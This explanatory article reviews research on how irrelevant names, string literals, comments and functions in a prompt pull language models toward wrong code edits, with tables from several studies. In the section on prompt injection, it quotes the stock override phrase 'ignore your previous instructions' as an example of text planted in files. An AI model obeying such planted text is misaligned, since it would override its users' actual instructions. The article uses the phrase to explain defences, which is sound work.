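# Distracting tokens in a prompt: how irrelevant names and strings in code pull language models toward wrong edits

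## What is a distracting token?

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A distracting token is a token in the prompt that is irrelevant to a code edit but leads the model to get the edit wrong. The prompt contains the user's request, if there is one, and surrounding code added by the editing software. Most of that code is irrelevant to the edit, but the model sometimes puts a name or quoted string from it where it doesn't belong. Researchers call this distraction, and they call the text responsible a distractor, whether it is one token or several.

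An invented example shows the problem. A "bucket" here is a named container for files in cloud storage.

```python
import settings

def archive_reports(client):
    client.copy_all("reports", "acme-archive")

def save_upload(client, file, bucket):
    client.put(bucket, file.name, file.read())
```

A user asks a model to make the `bucket` parameter of `save_upload` default to `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`. The correct edit changes one line to include `bucket=settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`, but the model writes `bucket="acme-archive"` instead. The program still runs without an error message, but every upload now goes to the archive unless the caller specifies a bucket. `"acme-archive"` is a string literal, which is text in quotation marks inside a program, while `bucket` and `save_upload` are identifiers, which are names the programmer chose.

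A model writes one token at a time, and the mistake happens at the token after `bucket=`. There the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the power of the gap between their logits. Suppose, for simplicity, that `settings` and `"acme` are each one token. If the correct token, `settings`, has a logit margin of 3 over `"acme`, it is about 20 times as probable. If the archive function's presence in the file then raises the logit of `"acme` by 4, the margin falls to −1 and `"acme` becomes about 2.7 times as probable as `settings`. Once the model has written `"acme`, it is likely to write the rest of the literal.

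A literal several lines up can affect a candidate token's score because components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the position the model is predicting. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the term "contextual entrainment" for the rise in a token's logit when that token has appeared earlier in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant.

### Four settings in which models change code

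*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, defines code completion as a strict continuation of the code before the cursor. A developer who has typed `bucket=` sees a suggested completion and accepts or ignores it. Nobody has told the model what the default should be, so the right answer is whatever the developer was about to type.

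In instructed editing, the setting of the invented example, the model also receives a request. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the task as a function M(c, I) → c′, which takes the original code c and an instruction I and returns the modified code c′. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected real requests through a VS Code extension and found that the median user highlights 138 tokens for the model to change, in files that typically contain about 4,500. When the whole file goes into the prompt, about 97% of the code is outside the user's highlight.

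In next-edit prediction, the model again receives no request. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as predicting both the location and the content of the next change from the developer's recent edits. Copilot's nearby version covers a window from two lines before the cursor to five lines after it, while its long-distance version can propose a change elsewhere in the file or in another file. The prompt for Copilot's unified model includes the current file, the edit history and code snippets that the developer recently viewed. A developer who glanced at an archive module a minute ago may therefore have put `"acme-archive"` in the prompt without knowing it.

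Coding agents are programs in which a model searches, opens and changes files by calling tools. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the model usually views a file, then sends a replacement command with the old text and the new text. The old text must match the file exactly, and Anthropic tells developers to return an error when it matches nowhere or in several places. No comparable check applies to the new text, so the tool would insert `"acme-archive"` just as it would insert the right answer. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that five use this kind of exact replacement. Eight of the 13 leave the model to find code with keyword searches, which return every line that matches. In the invented file, a search for `client` returns lines from both the archive function and the upload function.

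### A test for distractors

A distractor is material in the prompt that does not change the correct answer but moves the model's output away from it. To test for one, we can change the material, keep everything else the same, and check whether the correct answer stays the same and whether the output changes. In the example, if we replace `"acme-archive"` with `"blue-ledger"`, the user still wants `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`. If the model now writes `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET` or `"blue-ledger"`, the original literal was a distractor. If the model still writes `"acme-archive"`, the string came from somewhere else.

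A literal can distract the model somewhat even if the right token still ranks first, for example by cutting that token's logit margin from 3 to 1. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measure the degree of distraction in question answering. They give a model a question and a passage that does not contain the answer, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" in such cases. They define the passage's distracting effect as one minus the probability of that reply. The score depends on the passage, the question and the model, although scores correlated highly across the seven open models they tested (3 to 70 billion parameters). They also mention the alternative of comparing answers with and without the passage. This comparison is more natural for code edits, because the user wants an edit and abstaining is seldom the right reply.

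Niu and colleagues credit the term "distraction" to Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, though work on question answering had used "distracting sentences" as early as 2017. Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI models from 2022 on school arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence added, such as a remark about the age of someone's father. Of the problems a model had solved without the extra sentence, at most 18% stayed solved no matter which of the tested sentences was added. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, later ran a similar test on synthetic problems, which let them control exactly where the distractors went.

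### Conventions, old definitions and false comments

The test gives a clear result for the invented example because the user named the value. If the user had only asked for a sensible default for `bucket`, and every other function in the project defaulted to `"acme-archive"`, that string would be good evidence of the right default. Changing it everywhere would then change the right answer, so it would not count as a distractor. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) treats such conventions as norms of the repository, equal to its written requirements, as long as the source code supports them.

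Agents closely follow the conventions they find in existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents tasks with two acceptable solutions, such as returning an identifier as a number or as a string, and wrote hidden tests that passed either one. When all the existing code used the form the agents would not have chosen on their own, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. This is hardly distraction, since the task description told them to follow the project's conventions. But when the code contained only one example of that form, moving the example between files that handled the same kind of data could shift adoption from 0% to 100%. It is hard to see why the right answer should depend on which of those files holds the example, although neither answer was wrong.

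Once the task explicitly states that the new code must return strings, older code that returns numbers is irrelevant, and copying it becomes an error. Zhu and colleagues tested such a rule with two agents and two of the solution pairs. The agents used the required form and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 without guidance, so they could evidently ignore the older code when told to.

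An out-of-date definition is harder to classify. Suppose the prompt contains last year's version of `client.put`, which took the file name before the bucket. The correct call depends on the version the project runs today, so editing the old copy doesn't change which call is correct. If the current definition is also in the prompt and the model follows the old one, the old copy is a distractor. If the current definition is absent, the model lacks information it needs, and the old copy hides the gap by supplying a plausible answer. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) studies changed function signatures of this kind.

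Whether a false comment in code counts as a distractor depends on the task. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models could predict the output of short programs after comments that contradicted the code were inserted. Comments cannot change a program's output, so in this task they were clearly distractors. They lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, though the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed.

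Repair is different, because there the code may be wrong and the comment right. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* found that documentation (*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, 2026)

 helps an agent only when it carries an intention or a contract that the code does not show, and a comment that disagrees with the code may carry exactly that. The reverse also occurs: according to *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), comments generated from the buggy version of a program did not help models repair it and could mislead them. Before anyone can apply the test to such a comment, someone has to decide whether the comment or the code states what the programmer meant.

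Comments about a different problem are clearly distracting. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed comment blocks at the start of four small models' answers and let the models continue from there. Comments describing a correct solution raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, slightly more than the 17.9-point drop from random text of the same length. The comments were part of the model's own answer, where they serve as its plan, so these figures may overstate the effect of the same text in a repository file.

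### Orders, gaps and inability

Prompt injection also misleads a model through text it reads, but that text is an instruction, such as "ignore your previous instructions", that someone has planted in a web page or file. The literal `"acme-archive"` is not an instruction, and this difference matters for defences. Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that developers train models to rank instructions from the system and the user above text returned by tools, including file contents. That ranking is for deciding which instructions to follow, so it has no obvious application to a string that contains none.

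Xu and Wu's experiment shows how an outdated instruction differs from a distractor. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, so it had not overlooked the code, but it still mostly followed the file. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Unlike a distractor, both the file and the code were relevant to the choice, and the agents had to decide which to follow.

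Missing information produces errors that look much like distraction. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) separates cases where the prompt lacks the information needed to answer a question from cases where the model fails to use information the prompt contains. Larger models of that time, such as GPT-4o, did well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In the invented example, the request supplies `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`. If the user had asked for "the upload bucket from our settings" without showing the settings file, a wrong name would be weak evidence that the archive function had distracted the model.

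A wrong edit is also not evidence of a distractor if the model would have failed without it. Shi and colleagues guarded against this by choosing 100 base problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve before they added any distractors. The equivalent check for code is to confirm that the model makes the edit correctly when the suspect string is removed.

### Why "irrelevant" is hard to define

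Most studies describe distractors as irrelevant text, but that description is too broad. Niu and colleagues call distraction "easy to grasp but difficult to define precisely". They pair the question of which continent Greece is on with four sentences: that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia, that Greece is in Asia, and that colorless green ideas sleep furiously. None contains the information needed to answer correctly, but we wouldn't expect all four to have the same effect. Shi and colleagues had already measured such a difference. With one common prompting method, accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic.

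Some unrelated text can help. Given the opening "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the small open model Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". When Niu and colleagues put a sentence about Russia's primary language in front, the top candidates shifted to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence doesn't mention Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be the name of a language. An unrelated function can help with a code edit in the same way, for example by showing how the project writes default values.

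A stricter definition may exclude tokens that do distract a model. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests questions about long stretches of code, counts a snippet as irrelevant if it has no similarity to the correct answer and contains no information relevant to the question. By that standard, `"acme-archive"` might not count as irrelevant, because both it and the correct answer name buckets. That resemblance is probably part of why it can mislead a model.

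The test avoids the word because it depends only on the correct answer and the output. To apply it, someone must know the correct answer and know that it stays correct after the change. An explicit request usually settles this. In completion and next-edit prediction, the developer has stated no intention, so the best available evidence is often what they typed next.

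## Do models copy irrelevant code into what they write?

Early code-completion models often copied irrelevant code into their answers. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) put one irrelevant function in front of a programming problem and counted how often its body reappeared in the answer. They tested OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen (about 6 billion parameters), both long obsolete.

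The 164 problems came from HumanEval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, with a few example calls. The model writes the body, and unit tests check whether it works. The docstring states what the developer wants, which can be unclear in ordinary completion.

Jones and Steinhardt built the irrelevant function from the first line and docstring of another HumanEval problem, picked at random, plus a one-line body. One of their illustrations looks roughly like this:

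```python
def sum(x, y):
    """Returns the sum of x and y"""
    print("Hello world!")

def concatenate(s):
    """Returns the concatenation of all strings in s"""
```

Codex completed `concatenate` with `print("Hello world!")`. Without the function added before it, Codex wrote a correct solution. The table gives the results, in percent, for all five function bodies tested. Each arrow runs from the result without the added function to the result with it.

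| Body of the added function | Codex: problems solved | Codex: answers containing the line | CodeGen: problems solved | CodeGen: answers containing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 32.9 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 91.7 | 25.6 → 1.5 | 0.0 → 79.3 |
| `pass` | 32.9 → 3.0 | 9.7 → 92.7 | 25.6 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 78.7 |
| `assert False` | 32.9 → 3.3 | 0.0 → 92.7 | 25.6 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 72.6 |
| `return False` | 32.9 → 4.9 | 11.5 → 65.6 | 25.6 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 64.6 |
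| `print("Hello world!")` | 32.9 → 10.6 | 0.0 → 62.2 | 25.6 → 11.0 | 0.0 → 58.2 |

Codex solved 10.6% of the problems with the "Hello world!" function in front, compared with 32.9% without it, and repeated the function's line word for word in 62.2% of its answers. Copying can explain most of that drop. If Codex had copied the line equally often on easy and hard problems, and had still solved 32.9% of the rest, it would have solved about 12.4% overall. The same calculation for `return False` gives 11.3%, but Codex actually solved 4.9%. Either Codex copied that line mostly on problems it could otherwise solve, or the added function also caused errors in answers that didn't copy the line.

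These one-line bodies are distractors because replacing `pass` with `print("Hello world!")` changes what the models write, even though the second docstring and its tests stay the same.

### Is the copying a reasonable guess?

Codex and CodeGen learned to predict how code continues, and a programmer who has left one function as an unfinished placeholder, or stub, has often left the next one unfinished too. After one stub, another may well be the most likely continuation. Jones and Steinhardt concede in their discussion that in code on GitHub, a function may tend to consist of `pass` if the one before it does. On this reading, the models' predictions were reasonable, and the mistake was to expect models trained to predict code to implement what the docstring describes.

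The models probably copied these lines partly because the file looked unfinished. In the table, Codex copied the three lines that programmers use as placeholders in about 92% of its answers, but it copied `return False` and the "Hello world!" line in only 62–66%. CodeGen shows a smaller gap in the same direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because hardly any real file prints "Hello world!" in one function after another, yet Codex still copied that line in most of its answers.

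Jones and Steinhardt's best evidence against the charitable reading is that the models wrote `return False` even in functions whose first line declares a different return type. The 65.6% figure overstates how often this happened, because it also counts functions that may properly return `False`. Codex wrote the line in 11.5% of its answers without any prompting. Python also treats `False` as a kind of integer, so a type checker would accept it in a function declared to return an integer, but not in one declared to return, say, a string or a list. Even so, a model that writes `return False` at the end of a function declared to return a list has copied the neighbouring function despite a declaration just above the line it is writing.

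The guess is harder to defend in instructed editing, where stubs elsewhere in the file are no reason to depart from the user's request.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that the added function contains both a string, `print("Hello world!")`, and a pattern, a docstring followed by a single line of code. Codex may have copied the string because its earlier appearance made its tokens more probable at any later position. Or it may have reached the end of a second docstring and repeated what followed the first. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote what came after it, can produce this kind of repetition. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the line always followed a docstring, and so did the gap Codex had to fill.

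The pattern is much weaker in the upload function example. `"acme-archive"` comes after a comma in a function call, while the model has to write a value after `bucket=`. If Codex was mainly repeating a pattern, we can't infer much from the 62% figure about how often a model would make that mistake.

### A similar function with a mistake in it

Jones and Steinhardt's second experiment makes the pattern explanation more plausible. They took the idea from anchoring, the human tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. In this version the added function was relevant but wrong. It had the same name and parameters as the function to be completed, began with the first few lines of a correct solution, and then went astray. One set of wrong lines looped over the parameters and printed them:

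```python
for var in [var1, var2]:
    print(var)
```

The model then had to finish the real problem, which began with the same correct opening lines. Jones and Steinhardt varied the number of opening lines from zero to eight and dropped problems whose whole solution would have appeared in the prompt.

With no opening lines, the wrong function did not lower Codex's score. Codex solved 34.1% of the problems with it and 32.9% without it. With one opening line, the wrong function lowered the score from 47.2% to 29.9%. The loop appeared in 60.6% of Codex's answers, and 39.4% of the answers were exact copies of the wrong function. With four opening lines, the score fell from 60.6% to 46.5%, and 14.1% of the answers were exact copies.

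The wrong function was in the prompt with both zero opening lines and one, so its presence alone did little. The damage came with the first line, when the text just before the gap matched the text just before the wrong lines. CodeGen lost a few points even with no opening lines, but its exact copies also rose from 7.9% to 40.2% with the first one. The one-line condition covers 127 problems instead of 164, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in copying.

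The models often mixed code from the wrong function into their own solutions. For example, the problem `common` asks for the elements that two lists share. Codex copied the wrong function's loop over both lists, then checked whether each element of the first list was in either list. Every element of the first list passes that check, so the function returns the whole first list. However, when the prompt included at least one opening line, between 3% and 11% of Codex's answers contained the loop and still passed all the tests.

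A second set of wrong lines joined the parameters into one string and returned it as `tmp`. When given at least one opening line, Codex wrote `return tmp` in 26–45% of its answers, depending on the number of lines. It copied the whole function in at most about 12%, so not all the answers containing `return tmp` were full copies.

The models evidently had some other reason for copying the wrong function than that it shared a name with the one they were completing. Jones and Steinhardt tested this by adding a 1 to the first function's name and a 2 to the second's. They describe the resulting changes as negligible, which is about right for accuracy. With one opening line and the printing loop, Codex solved 26.8% of the problems, down from 29.9%. But exact copying rose from 39.4% to 48.0%, and with no opening lines it rose from 7.3% to 20.6%. If anything, the shared name had reduced copying,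 perhaps because few files define the same function twice in the same way.

Jones and Steinhardt also tested GPT-3, a general language model, for anchoring with 14 factual questions. Before asking for the length of the Mississippi, for example, they stated that it was greater than 1,000 miles. When the stated number was 50% above or below the truth, GPT-3's estimate moved towards it in 43% of cases and away from it in 11%. But about a third of the answers were gibberish, and with so few questions the result is only suggestive.

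Newer models show a related bias when they judge code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested whether a verdict placed in the prompt would sway models looking for security vulnerabilities. Six models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, moved towards the suggested verdict. A GPT model moved away from it, and a Mistral model moved in different directions depending on the version of the suggested verdict. This differs from being misled by an unrelated function, because a model may have some reason to trust an opinion about the code it is judging.

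### Codex and the wrongly deleted files

Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for a function that deletes the files in a folder that import all of several named packages. When one prompt listed statsmodels, plotly, seaborn and scipy, Codex wrote code that deleted any file importing statsmodels, whether or not it imported the other three. This is the most alarming result in their paper, though it has little to do with distractors.

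With one or two packages in the list, Codex got the condition right 90% of the time. With three or more, it wrote code that would delete the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts. This code would usually delete files that imported any one of the packages, but as the list grew, Codex increasingly checked only for the first package. Rewording the prompt as a description under the function's first line gave similar results, but Codex made harmless errors more often.

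Every package name in those prompts was part of the request, so none was a distractor. Codex replaced a complicated condition with a simpler one. The experiment still shows that a small error in generated code can be destructive, and an upload function that silently writes to the wrong bucket could also be destructive.

### Missing cues, inert code and false messages

Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, removed helpful cues instead of adding irrelevant ones. They replaced the function's name with `func`, deleted keywords from the description, or deleted the example calls. A filter allowed them to delete a keyword only if the rest of the prompt still contained the same information. For example, they could delete "the list" from a problem about reversing a list because the function's name and input type both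 referred to a list.

They tested five model families, the largest being Codex and Bloom, and found that such minor changes were enough to make models fail. This is evidence that the models relied on superficial cues. It doesn't show that they copied irrelevant ones, although a model that relies heavily on names is presumably easier to mislead with a bad name.

Unrelated code can also ruin a completion without being copied into it. In one example from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the prompt given to the 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen contained an inserted loop that did nothing useful. The model wrote only a blank line after the loop, possibly because a `return` inside it made the function look finished. Such insertions did the most damage when the model had to continue directly after them.

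Besides the false comments described earlier, Lam and colleagues inserted other kinds of material into programs and measured how each affected models' ability to predict the output. Some of the programs were synthetic functions, each named `f`, and others were solutions that people had submitted to the programming site LeetCode. The table shows the models' average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when they answered without reasoning step by step.

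| Inserted material | Synthetic functions | Human-written solutions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| False messages in print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| False hints about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

The inert code included branches that could never run, functions that nothing called, and global variables with the same names as local ones. It hurt the models' performance about half as much as the false comments did. False statements in English seem to mislead these models more than inert code does, at least when the task is to work out what a program does.

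The print statements come closest to string literals, because their messages are quoted strings in code that runs. They misled the models about as much as comments did. But each message made a false claim about the program, and the models were asked to predict an output, not edit code, so we can't tell from this result whether a neutral name like `"acme-archive"` would end up in an edit.

The harm also depended on the task. When Lam and colleagues instead asked models for an input that would produce a given output, the false comments improved accuracy by about 4% in relative terms. Several inputs can produce the same output, and the comments apparently led models to choose easy ones.

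In the final version of Lam and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average relative drop in output prediction from 23.2% to 13.8%. Three models trained to reason at length (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B) lost less than two points even when Lam and colleagues combined inert code with renamed variables and convoluted conditions. But when given false hints, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting lost 13 points on the synthetic functions and 28 on the human-written ones, while DeepSeek-R1 lost at most 2.3.

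When asked to find bugs, models sometimes pointed to irrelevant code. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in each of 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which line was wrong. When a model found the fault, they changed the program in ways that didn't affect its behaviour and asked again. The models then missed the same fault 78% of the time. When the change added dead code, which never runs or has no effect, the models found only 20.4% of the faults they had found before.

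One program simulated a car and had a wrong offset in the car's vertical movement. The dead code defined a function for logging sensor values. The model identified the sensor-logging call as the fault, but that call never ran and so could not have caused the error.

Some of the misses may have had nothing to do with the content of the added code. A model that finds a fault once may miss it on a second try, and inserted code can push the fault further down the file. Position mattered a lot in this experiment, where 56% of the faults that models found were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% were in the last. Chance on a second try would not explain why accuracy kept falling as Haroon and colleagues made more changes. In Python, it fell from 42.9% with one change to 29.3% with eight. Length and position could still explain part of that drop.

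### Tests of newer models and of edits

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses decoy files, which are the closest thing to an inserted distractor in recent tests with real editing tasks. The researchers altered the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, without changing how the programs behaved. They renamed the file that the agent was likely to need and placed copies of it nearby with some details changed. They also routed imports through chains of intermediate files and moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

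Together, these changes cut the average share of issues that eight models resolved from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held up best, falling from 75.2% to 63.2%. Each kind of change lowered the share by itself. But the change that included decoys also renamed the true file, so the drop doesn't show how often an agent edited a decoy or copied from it.

Agents did worse when Li and colleagues moved constants away from the code that used them. A literal close to the edit is often what the model needs, so a model that learned to ignore nearby strings would make other mistakes.

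Models sometimes copy names from irrelevant examples when they write about code. *CoRaCMG* (2025) gave models a code change, along with a similar past change and its description, and asked them to describe the new one. It lists "Identifier Copying Error" among the failures, in which the model imitated the example too mechanically. The output is a description for other programmers, so a wrong name misleads a reader but does not alter the program.

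Other recent studies either did not plant distractors or did not test edits. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) surrounded a function with 20 to 80 others, but it chose ones unrelated to the target to study position and length, and it tested recall and prediction rather than edits. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* planted irrelevant snippets but tested question answering. Chi and colleagues tested edits and found that including the user's highlighted code raised the success rate of five out of seven models, but they did not add irrelevant strings. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how far models change code beyond what a fix requires, whatever the cause.

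No published experiment appears to have measured how often a current model copies a single irrelevant string literal, planted in a file, into its edit of that file.

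## Do misleading names outweigh what the code does?

In most of the experiments so far, the distracting text stood outside the code that the model had to work on. Misleading words can also sit inside that code, as the names of its functions and variables. To measure how much models rely on names, researchers use semantics-preserving renaming, which means changing identifiers consistently so that the program behaves exactly as before. Here is a five-line function with three sets of names:

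```python
def largest(prices):
    best = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        if price > best: best = price
    return best

def func0(para0):
    var0 = para0[0]
    for var1 in para0:
        if var1 > var0: var0 = var1
    return var0

def sum_prices(prices):
    total = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        if price > total: total = price
    return total
```

All three versions return 9 for the list `[4, 9, 2]`. The top version has informative names, the middle one has placeholders, and the bottom one, `sum_prices`, has misleading names that suggest it adds up prices. If a model predicts 9 for the first two versions but 15 for `sum_prices`, it has followed the names instead of the code. The names are then distractors, because changing them doesn't change the correct answer.

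As with comments, names become useful when the task is to repair the code. If a user asks the model to fix `sum_prices`, the name is good evidence that the function should return 15 and that the comparison is the bug.

### Names borrowed from another program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built Face/Off, a framework that shows a model the same code under several sets of names. "Perturbative" names are similar in meaning to the originals. "Anonymous" names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. "Confusing" names come from a randomly chosen donor program. The researchers renamed only identifiers defined inside the snippet and checked that nothing else in the program had changed.

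They tested four tasks:

- **Matching:** decide whether a description fits the code. Half of the descriptions did.
- **Search:** rank pieces of code by how well they fit a description. The score is 100 if the right code always comes first, and a second place counts half.
- **Summary:** describe the code in one sentence. The score (ROUGE-L) measures overlap in wording with a human-written description.
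- **Completion:** finish a HumanEval function from its first line and the start of its body, without the problem description. The score is the percentage of functions that pass the tests.

The study appeared in September 2026, but its large models date from 2024 and are several generations old.

| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
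| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Search | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summary | GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Summary | Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
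| Summary | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Summary | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-3.5's matching score with placeholders as 71.5.)

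Misleading names produced the lowest score in every row. In the matching task, most of the extra errors came from models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-3.5 accepted 57% of the correct descriptions when the code had its original names and only 15% when the names were misleading. Four small models that the researchers trained to write summaries lost about 10 or 11 points from starting scores of 20 to 23.

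On completion, unlike the other tasks, all four models did better with placeholders than with similar names. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that an almost-right name may be worse than no name.

Function names seem to matter most, even though a function's name usually appeared only once in the snippet. Replacing a single function name gave an average summary score of 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable.

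### Did the names steer the answers?

These drops don't show that the names misled the models, because a model might also do worse if the original names held information it needed or if the renamed code looks unlike the code it was trained on. The summary scores are also harder to interpret because human descriptions tend to share words with the original names. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each snippet, GPT-3.5's summaries still scored 15.0, the same as with placeholder names. A summary can apparently reach that score by using the right words, even when the code no longer forms a program.

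The direction of the errors is better evidence of whether the names steer the model. If they do, its answers should move towards what the donor program does, whereas if renaming only removes information, the wrong answers should have no special connection to that program.

Shen and colleagues tested this by showing the models a piece of code with two descriptions, its own and the donor's, and asking which one matched the code.

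| Model | Original | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The three stronger models could choose almost perfectly without any informative names, so the 21–27% they got wrong with misleading names must be due to the donor's names rather than a loss of information. However, a model that was merely confused by the conflict and guessed would also pick the donor's description half the time, and no model picked it more often than that.

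With misleading names, the summaries were closer to the donor's description than to a random one, which helps rule out guessing, but they were closest to the correct description. Some of the resemblance to the donor's description may come from summaries that describe the code correctly but repeat a misleading name.

In one example, the original function computed the mean absolute deviation of a list, and its body began by taking the average. GPT-3.5 completed it correctly when the names were replaced with placeholders. When the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count`, the model instead wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference. But the problem description was missing, so the function's name was one of the few clues to what the programmer wanted, and a human might well have followed it too.

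### When the code settles the answer

Names mattered much less in a control experiment on variable types, such as number, text or list. From 217 Python projects, Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type the nearby code determined. They replaced each variable's name with a placeholder or a real name that usually goes with a different type.

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
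|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the results differed statistically significantly from those with the original names, and GPT-4o-mini did best with the misleading ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less effect when a model can work out the answer from local code. That's plausible, but they changed only one name per snippet here, whereas they changed all the eligible names in the main experiments. That could explain part of the smaller effect.

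### Attempts to reduce the reliance

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on the summary task. For the large models, they changed the prompt. In some prompts they included examples of renamed code with correct answers. In others they warned the model that the names might have been altered and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several of these prompts helped, but with all of them the models still did worse on misleading names than on the original ones.

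Training three small models only on code with placeholder names raised their scores on code with misleading names by 3.3 to 4.0 points and lowered their scores on code with original names by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Training on an even mix of original and placeholder code lowered the scores on original names by less than a point, but it also raised the scores on misleading names by less than a point.

If a model were given only code with original names and code with misleading names, the gains from placeholder-only training would outweigh the losses once the misleading code made up about 20% to 35% of the total, depending on the model. The share of misleading code in practice is surely much lower.

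### Newer models

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-Coder 480B and Llama 4 Maverick. Removing the informative names from Python classes lowered the quality of GPT-4o's class summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, as scored by GPT-4o itself. The other models lost 11 to 20 points. In one example, GPT-4o identified the original code as a Minesweeper game, but without the names it only described grid updates line by line.

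That is mostly lost information, not distraction. Summaries of competitive-programming solutions lost at most 5.6 points, probably because those programs already use names like `a` and `n`.

The results for predicting a program's output are more surprising, because names don't affect the output. Le and colleagues tested four models on 37 classes and 96 competition solutions. Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, lowered every model's accuracy on both sets of programs, by 0.3 to 8.9 points. Names that were hard to tell apart, made of characters like `1` and `l`, did more harm in six of the eight comparisons, and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the competition solutions from 80.2% to 56.4%. Those names don't suggest a wrong meaning, so the models probably lost track of which variable was which. This is another reason not to treat a drop in accuracy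 as proof that a name misled a model.

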